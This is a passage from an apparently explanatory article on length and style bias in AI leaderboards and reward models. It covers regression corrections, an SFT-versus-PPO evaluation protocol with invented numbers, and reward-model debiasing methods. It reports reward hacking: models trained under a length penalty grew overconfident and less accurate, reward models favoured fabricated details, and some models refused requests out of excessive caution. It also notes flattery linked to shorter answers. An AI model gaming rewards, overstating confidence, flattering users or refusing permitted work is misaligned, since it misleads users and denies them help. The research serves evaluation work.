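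Arena has since applied the same method to biases unrelated to style. In May 2026, it began to count votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. Those votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model the user had been talking to, so Arena added a term for each bias to the regression.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking with controls for length, formatting and loading time. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20 percent of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67 percent. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they associated the wait with careful thought. Controlling for loading time lowered the rank of Claude models that reason before they answer. If the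 reasoning made those answers both slower and better, the correction removed part of a real difference in quality.

### What a correction can remove or miss

Correcting for length can also remove credit for useful content. Suppose a model's answers are as long as the baseline's on half of the questions, and it wins 50 percent of those comparisons. On the other half, it adds a warning that readers need, which makes its answers longer, and it wins 70 percent. Its raw win rate is 60 percent. A regression will attribute the difference between the two halves to length, so the length-controlled win rate will be about 50 percent. The numbers would be the same if the extra text were padding that the judge liked.

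The method therefore can't show whether the exploitation view or the charitable view of longer answers is right. Dubois and colleagues describe length as an undesirable mediator, meaning that wins gained through length shouldn't count. This is an assumption, and people who hold the charitable view reject it. The equal-length comparison also doesn't specify how the answers would be made equal. A writer could cut repetition or facts from the long answer, or add to the short one, and a judge might react quite differently to each change.

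LMSYS notes that its data are observational, so something unmeasured may increase both length and quality. It gives the example of a question that needs reasoning, where an answer that explains the steps is both longer and more likely to be right. LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials to address this.

A correction also needs answers of similar length to compare. DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) applies length regression directly to the accuracy of models that answer questions about images. One of the company's models averaged about 30 tokens per answer, while Qwen3.5-4B averaged 1,284. Their length distributions overlapped by only 2.2 percent, and the researchers concluded that they could not match this pair. A regression would still have produced an estimate, but it would have depended almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. PPO can create a milder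 form of this problem, as it did for NRG on the WebGPT data.

Features that nobody has measured still affect the corrected score. If one model usually sounds more confident than another and voters like confidence, the regression includes that advantage in its estimate of the model's strength. Chen and colleagues' results show that tone still affected the ranks after the regression controlled for length and formatting. None of these leaderboards corrects for the persuasiveness of wrong arguments, which PPO increased in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

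A single coefficient also describes only the average voter on the average prompt, so a standard correction adjusts scores in the wrong direction for the minority of users who prefer shorter answers.

Preference scores adjusted for style still measure preference rather than accuracy. If voters fail to notice a false date, adjusting for headings will not correct for that mistake. In Ivison and colleagues' longer PPO run, the length-controlled win rate kept rising after accuracy on maths problems had started to fall. Researchers could add a term for correctness to the regression, but they would first have to mark the answers, and they could then report those marks directly.

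### A protocol for comparing an SFT model and a PPO model

A team can learn much more about what PPO has changed by combining four measurements on the same questions. The numbers in this example are invented.

**Mark the same questions for both models.** The team chooses 1,000 questions with reliable reference answers and has both models answer all of them. Graders mark each final answer as right or wrong without knowing which model wrote it. The SFT model gets 600 right and the PPO model gets 605:

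| | PPO model right | PPO model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model right | 560 | 40 |
| SFT model wrong | 45 | 355 |

Only the 85 questions on which the models differ provide evidence about a change in accuracy. If PPO had made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least as uneven as 45 to 40 would occur by chance about two times in three. The estimated improvement is half a percentage point, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.3 to +2.3 points. Testing each model on its own set of 1,000 questions would have given a margin of error of about 4.3 points in either direction, so using the same questions for both makes the test much more sensitive.

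The team also checks every claim in each answer and reports the share of claims that are correct and the number of distinct correct claims. The SFT answers average 8.0 correct and 1.0 false claims, while the PPO answers average 8.2 and 1.3. The share of correct claims falls slightly, from 89 to 86 percent, and readers get almost no additional correct information.

**A report should give the win rate before and after adjustment.** Judges see both answers to each of 1,000 questions in random order, and the PPO model wins 70 percent of the comparisons. The difference in accuracy is too small to explain this. Only one model is right on 85 of the questions, the PPO model on 45 and the SFT model on 40. On the other 915, both final answers are right or both are wrong. Even if the judges picked the right answer on all 85, the PPO model would need to win 655 of the other 915, or 72 percent, to reach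 700 wins. Judges who cared only about the final answer, and tossed a coin when both were right or both were wrong, would have given it a win rate of 50.25 percent.

So nearly all of the lead comes from something other than the final answer. Given the claim counts, extra information is an unlikely explanation, and length and style are the most likely ones. With the lengths and coefficient from the earlier example, the adjusted win rate is 66 percent. That figure doesn't establish that the PPO model is better in substance, because the adjustment covers only length and the assumed coefficient could be too low.

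**One correction is to condense the long answers and judge them again.** An editor or a language model shortens each PPO answer to about the length of the SFT answer, removes the headings and bold text, and keeps every claim, including the false ones. The team extracts the claims again to check that none has changed. New judges compare the condensed answers with the SFT answers, and the PPO model's win rate falls to 51 percent.

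This last step is an experiment, because the team changes the presentation itself instead of estimating its effect from whatever answers the models happened to write. Together the results look like this:

| Measure | SFT model | PPO model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 600 | 605 |
| Correct claims per answer | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| False claims per answer | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Share of claims correct | 89% | 86% |
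| Raw win rate | 30% | 70% |
| Win rate adjusted for length | 34% | 66% |
| Win rate after condensing | 49% | 51% |

Here the high win rate reflects length and style. The two models are about equally accurate, the PPO answers contain little more correct information, and their advantage disappears when the same claims appear in a shorter, plainer form. If the condensed answers had still won about 66 percent of the time, the team would have had to look for a difference in substance, such as a better choice of facts.

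Extreme compression made scores collapse in Feuer and colleagues' test, so the condensed text has to remain normal, readable prose. The rewriter also has its own style, so the team can have it rewrite the SFT answers too, without changing their length, to cancel out the effect. To check whether the judges are rewarding presentation, the team can lengthen the SFT answers without adding any claims and see whether the padded versions start to beat the originals.

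Questions with a single correct answer are easy to mark, but readers have the least use for extra detail in the answers. The team should therefore also include questions that call for an explanation or advice, have experts judge the answers, and report those results separately. PPO might improve explanations and advice even if it only adds padding to answers on single-answer questions.

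## Can training shorten answers without making them less accurate?

Training a model to give shorter answers may remove facts as well as padding, because training doesn't check that every claim survives, the way an editor can when condensing a finished answer. In mathematics, where a program can mark each answer, several training runs have cut length sharply without losing accuracy. There is less evidence for open questions, because most studies measured only whether judges liked the shorter answers. A 2026 experiment that also tested factual recall found a large drop in recall.

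### Taking length out of the reward

When Singhal and colleagues penalized length during PPO, the reward often stopped rising. Later methods mostly correct the reward model instead, so that adding text raises the reward less.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two outputs, a quality score *r<sub>Q</sub>* and a length score *r<sub>L</sub>*. During training, the sum of the two has to predict which answer people preferred. An extra term in the loss pushes everything related to length into the second score:

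$$|\rho(r_Q, \text{len})| - \rho(r_L, \text{len})$$

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The term is smallest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the length score and run PPO on the quality score.

On held-out human preferences, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.45 to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. But some length bias remained. When people had preferred the shorter answer, the quality score agreed with them 45 percent of the time, up from 39 percent for an ordinary reward model. Together with its accuracy on the other pairs, this implies that it scored the longer answer higher about 73 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the human raters. A correlation near zero across a whole dataset can therefore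 coexist with a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

Chen and colleagues compared trained models at matched average lengths of 230, 245 and 260 tokens. GPT-4 and eight college students both preferred the ODIN models to models trained with a length penalty. The students' guidelines asked them to value brevity, among other things. The team also measured accuracy on four benchmarks, and MMLU scores stayed within 0.2 points of the SFT model's. This suggests that the models kept their knowledge, but a multiple-choice test doesn't show whether their written answers were correct. All the ODIN models in this comparison wrote more than the SFT model, which averaged 220 tokens. The experiment therefore shows that PPO can add less text without harm, but doesn't show whether it can make answers shorter than the originals.

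Another approach takes less compute because it adjusts the reward model's scores without retraining the model. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), Huang, Qiu and colleagues estimate the average reward at each length and subtract it from each answer's score. Suppose answers of about 400 tokens average 3.0 and answers of about 100 tokens average 1.5. A 400-token answer that scored 3.2 then gets 0.2, and a 100-token answer that scored 2.0 gets 0.5, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

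To estimate the average for answer *i*, the method takes the answers closest to it in length and fits a straight line to their rewards, giving each neighbour *j* the weight

$$w_{ij} = \left(1 - \left(\frac{d_{ij}}{d_i}\right)^3\right)^3$$

where *d<sub>ij</sub>* is the difference in length and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference for the most distant neighbour included. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. The result is a smooth curve that can bend, unlike a fixed penalty per token. The method assumes that true quality does not depend on length, so, like the leaderboard corrections, it can remove credit for useful detail.

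Huang and colleagues report that calibration raised the scores of 33 reward models by an average of 2.9 points on RewardBench, which tests how well they rank pairs of answers. When they used the calibrated rewards for DPO, the length-controlled win rate was about 7 to 9.5 points higher than with the original rewards. Ordinary DPO had lowered average accuracy across eight benchmarks, and calibration recovered part of that loss, though accuracy on an individual benchmark could still have fallen.

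Causal regularization works during the training of the reward model. In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), Wang, Zhao and colleagues sort answers into bins by length and penalize the reward model if its scores are distributed differently from one bin to another:

$$\text{loss} = \text{ranking loss} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

*P<sub>m</sub>* is the distribution of rewards in bin *m*, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures the distance between two distributions. MMD compares more than the averages, so it would also detect a reward model that gave long answers more extreme scores. One version makes the comparison separately for preferred and rejected answers, which allows preferred answers to be longer overall.

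The idea is causal because the researchers want a reward that would stay the same if only an answer's length changed. Equal distributions are necessary for that but don't guarantee it. With PPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the corrected rewards produced higher win rates against the SFT model than an ordinary reward with a length penalty did. For length, Wang and colleagues measured only these win rates. They measured accuracy in a separate experiment on classifying reviews as positive or negative, where the spurious feature was a topic such as food or acting. Compared with an ordinary reward model, the version with separate comparisons raised accuracy on restaurant reviews to at least 97 percent but lowered it on film reviews by as much as 21 points.

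In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) compare answers of equal length. When a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, a language model rewrites A at B's length while keeping its meaning. If the reward model now prefers B, its original preference depended on length. They tested 49,861 pairs in which the longer answer had been preferred, using several rewrites of each. In 47 percent of the pairs, the preference reversed in more than half of the comparisons.

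They then trained the reward model on two kinds of pair. One kind teaches it to prefer B to the shortened A. The other holds length fixed and teaches it to prefer an answer to a version with details removed or facts replaced. No person judged the shortened pairs, so the method relies on the reward model's second choice being better than its first. The table shows what happened when the team ran PPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, with win rates against Llama 2 Chat:

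| Model | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2,061 | 25.7% | 17.0% |
| PPO, ordinary reward | 2,048 | 28.5% | 19.0% |
| PPO, ODIN reward | 1,026 | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| PPO, counterfactual reward | 1,118 | 32.6% | 37.2% |

Counterfactual training cut the average answer almost in half, and the shorter answers won more often even without a correction for length. This is the best preference result of the four methods, but it doesn't show that the answers were accurate, and the reward model behind it was not clearly reliable. That model ranked the better answer higher in 50.6 percent of RewardBench's pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. On the harder RewardBench 2, it scored higher than the original reward model on factual correctness (46 percent against 36) but lower on mathematics (24 percent against 35). ODIN did worse than the SFT model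 here, so this version of ODIN may not have trained properly.

### A penalty that made answers shorter and less accurate

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested the accuracy of a model trained to write less. They ran GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, and subtracted a fixed amount for each token:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens in } y}{100}$$

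They tried λ at 0, 4 and 8, with four runs at each value. At λ = 8, a hundred extra tokens lowered the reward by 8 points. Afterwards they tested the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. For the trivia questions, the models also output an estimate of how likely their answer was to be correct.

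| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

GRPO training without a penalty barely changed accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the damage. With the strongest penalty, the model was right 41 percent of the time, but its stated confidence was 84 percent. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a random correct answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one fell from 72 to 65 percent. This run would have looked successful to a team that checked only length and MMLU.

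Lamparth and colleagues explain the result by noting that a reward model usually favours several surface features at once. If a correction stops one of them from raising the reward, training can raise it through another. They call this reward bias substitution. Confidence is a likely substitute for length because phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" take up tokens, and reward models often score confident statements higher. Dropping the hedge therefore reduces the length penalty and may also raise the reward model's score. An independent audit of this reward model found other features that training could exploit, including invented supporting details and a fabricated quotation from a named official.

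This explanation fits the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, because removing "I'm not certain" from a correct answer doesn't make it wrong. The researchers did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores to the more confident answers in these runs. They also did not test whether the penalized model refused more questions, and a refusal would count as wrong. They consider more refusals unlikely, but their argument is about how confidence is scaled, which would not affect how refusals are counted.

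The size of the drop is also uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is 0.29 to 0.52, which suggests that the four runs differed a lot. At λ = 4, the fall in accuracy is within the margin of error.

The model's answers had little padding to remove. Training capped answers at 256 tokens, and GRPO without a penalty lengthened them by only 12 tokens. The strongest penalty shortened them to 22 tokens below the original model's average. Cutting answers below their original length may well do more harm than removing the hundred or more tokens that PPO sometimes adds. The experiment also used only one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and it used GRPO instead of PPO.

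Two PPO experiments provide some related evidence. In 2025, Miao and colleagues applied Singhal and colleagues' length penalty to three newer models. Win rates still fell late in training, and the models had begun to refuse requests out of excessive caution. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but did not compare refusal rates with and without the penalty. In 2023, Wu and colleagues used PPO with separate rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness. Giving relevance more weight shortened the answers, and their factuality and completeness scores fell. These scores came from the reward models used in training, so they are weaker evidence than checking the answers against a key would be.

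Short answers may also be more likely to agree with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery. But the models in the GRPO runs did not become significantly more or less likely to abandon an answer when challenged.

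### Why a fixed test set can't show that a correction worked

Researchers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, measuring whether its scores still depend on length and whether it still picks the better answer. But the trained language model will write different answers, and *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that scores on the fixed set can't determine what those answers will be like.

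A simplified version of the proof uses three features of an answer: length, confidence and true quality. The reward model gives one point for each unit of each feature, and the correction removes the points for length. In the fixed test set, the three features are unrelated, so the correction appears to remove the length bias and nothing else. After training, the averages change as follows:

$$\text{change in confidence} = -\frac{\rho_{\text{confidence}}}{\beta}, \qquad \text{change in quality} = -\frac{\rho_{\text{quality}}}{\beta}$$

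Each ρ is the correlation of that feature with length among the answers that the language model wrote before training, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Neither ρ can be found from the test set. The same corrected reward model can therefore have four different results, depending on the language model that a team trains with it:

| In the starting model's answers | After training with the correction | Outcome |
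|---|---|---|
| Longer ones are worse but equally confident | Quality rises, confidence stays the same | Successful correction |
| Longer ones are worse and less confident | Quality and confidence both rise | Contaminated success |
| Longer ones are better and less confident | Quality falls, confidence rises | Bias substitution |
| Longer ones are better but equally confident | Quality falls, confidence stays the same | Overcorrection |

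Removing the reward for length improves a model's writing if its long answers mostly repeat themselves, but removes facts if the extra length is mostly facts. A larger test set doesn't help predict which will happen, even if the true quality of every answer in it is known, because it doesn't include the answers that another model would write.

The definitions are so strict that any change in another spurious feature counts as contamination, even a fall in overconfidence, which most users would welcome. Despite the proof, fixed tests are a useful first filter. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained ten reward models on preference labels with different amounts of noise. The models' accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the results of PPO, but some models with similar accuracy led to quite different results.

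A team has to use a correction to find out how it affects answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing a short run of PPO or GRPO, or best-of-*n* sampling, with at least two different language models, then measuring the quality, length, confidence and flattery of the answers. This takes much more compute than scoring a fixed set of answers, which probably explains why few teams do it.

### Re-testing published methods

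Lamparth and colleagues applied this advice to two published corrections: post-hoc calibration, and Fein and colleagues' method of editing a reward model's internal activations. They had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each prompt, then used each of the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' study to choose the best one, with and without each correction.

Across all AlpacaEval answers pooled, calibration reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model that picks the best of 64 answers compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. After calibration, most of the reward models tended to give shorter answers to the same prompt higher rewards. The clearest case was Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, whose correlation within prompts went from +0.09 to −0.23.

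The next table shows how each correction changed the choices. The win rates are length-controlled and compare the answers chosen with the correction to those chosen without it.

| Reward model | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, activation editing | GSM8K accuracy, no correction | GSM8K accuracy, calibration | GSM8K accuracy, activation editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
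| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

Activation editing did better overall. Both methods lowered the win rate for the AllenAI model, which already slightly favoured shorter answers, and calibration also lowered its accuracy on maths problems by 3.6 points. Most of the other changes in accuracy were tiny. The researchers used one untuned setting of the calibration method for all five reward models. Fein, Lamparth and Kochenderfer worked on both the activation-editing paper and this re-test, so an independent comparison would be useful.

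The team then surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference training and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a correction had succeeded. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, though for two of the five that finding came from the re-test. Another twelve, including ODIN, causal regularization and counterfactual pairs, reported better answers after training or selection but did not measure enough other biases to rule out that one bias had replaced another. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a trained model's answers.

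One of the five is Park and colleagues' length penalty for DPO. In their summarization experiment with a weak KL penalty, the length penalty lowered the win rate from about 56 to 45 percent. Park and colleagues considered the drop statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant.

The survey's result is partly due to its demanding standard. A study that found shorter, better answers but didn't measure confidence counts as unproven, not as a failure. But the evidence is still missing, since none of the 30 works measured confidence in a trained model's answers. Researchers who already have a trained model to test could provide it with little extra work.

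### Where shorter answers stayed accurate

Several experiments described earlier shortened answers without a general loss of accuracy. Fatemi and colleagues and Nohara and colleagues each cut the length of a model's reasoning by about half, and Dr. GRPO shortened wrong answers by changing only the loss.

These experiments differ from Lamparth and colleagues' GRPO runs with a length penalty in two ways. Their reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, so a model whose answers became shorter but less accurate would have lost reward for the errors. No part of the reward in the GRPO runs compared the answer with a known fact. The reasoning models also wrote thousands of tokens per problem, many of them apparently unnecessary, while the small Llama model's answers started at 192 tokens.

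A reward that checks claims might offer similar protection on open questions. Training on Lin and colleagues' preference pairs, which were chosen for accuracy, reduced false claims without losing correct ones but shortened answers only slightly. Rewarding accuracy alone can shorten answers too much, so Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added a reward for correct detail.

Training can shorten answers without making them less accurate when the answers contain unnecessary text and the reward drops if a response omits the correct answer or gives a false one. On open questions, a preference model usually supplies the reward, and it often fails to penalize these errors. Results from ODIN and counterfactual pairs suggest that better reward models can reduce padding there too, but a developer would still need to check the facts in the new answers.

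### Letting users choose the length

A single trained length can't suit everyone, so some AI companies make length adjustable. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave software developers a verbosity setting of low, medium or high. This affects the length of the final answer, while a separate setting controls how much the model reasons beforehand. Explicit instructions take priority over the verbosity setting, so if a user asks for a five-paragraph essay, the model should write five paragraphs at any level, though the paragraphs may be longer or shorter.

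OpenAI also addressed length in the first version of its Model Spec, a May 2024 document that describes how its models should behave. The company asked for thorough but efficient answers, reasoning that detail is useful to readers but redundant text wastes their time and the money of developers who pay by the token.

People can also ask for a short answer, but the request may change more than length. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, added a single style instruction to the prompts of three models, including GPT-5 mini, and had another model compare the results with ordinary answers. When the instruction was to be concise, that model rated the answers more expert than ordinary ones only 26 percent of the time, and more helpful only 23 percent of the time. The instruction to be "efficient" also shortened answers, but they were rated more expert 38 percent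 of the time and more helpful 34 percent of the time.

Asking for both brevity and expertise did not solve the problem. With Llama 3, the combined instruction raised the share of answers that seemed more expert than ordinary ones from 28 to 71 percent. But the share that seemed more concise fell from 81 to 48 percent, so the answers were no longer noticeably brief. Cho and colleagues measured impressions rather than accuracy, and their judge was a small model that may rate longer answers as more expert. *Remembered as Brief* is better evidence of the harm brevity can do, because it counted the items critical to a decision that short answers left out.
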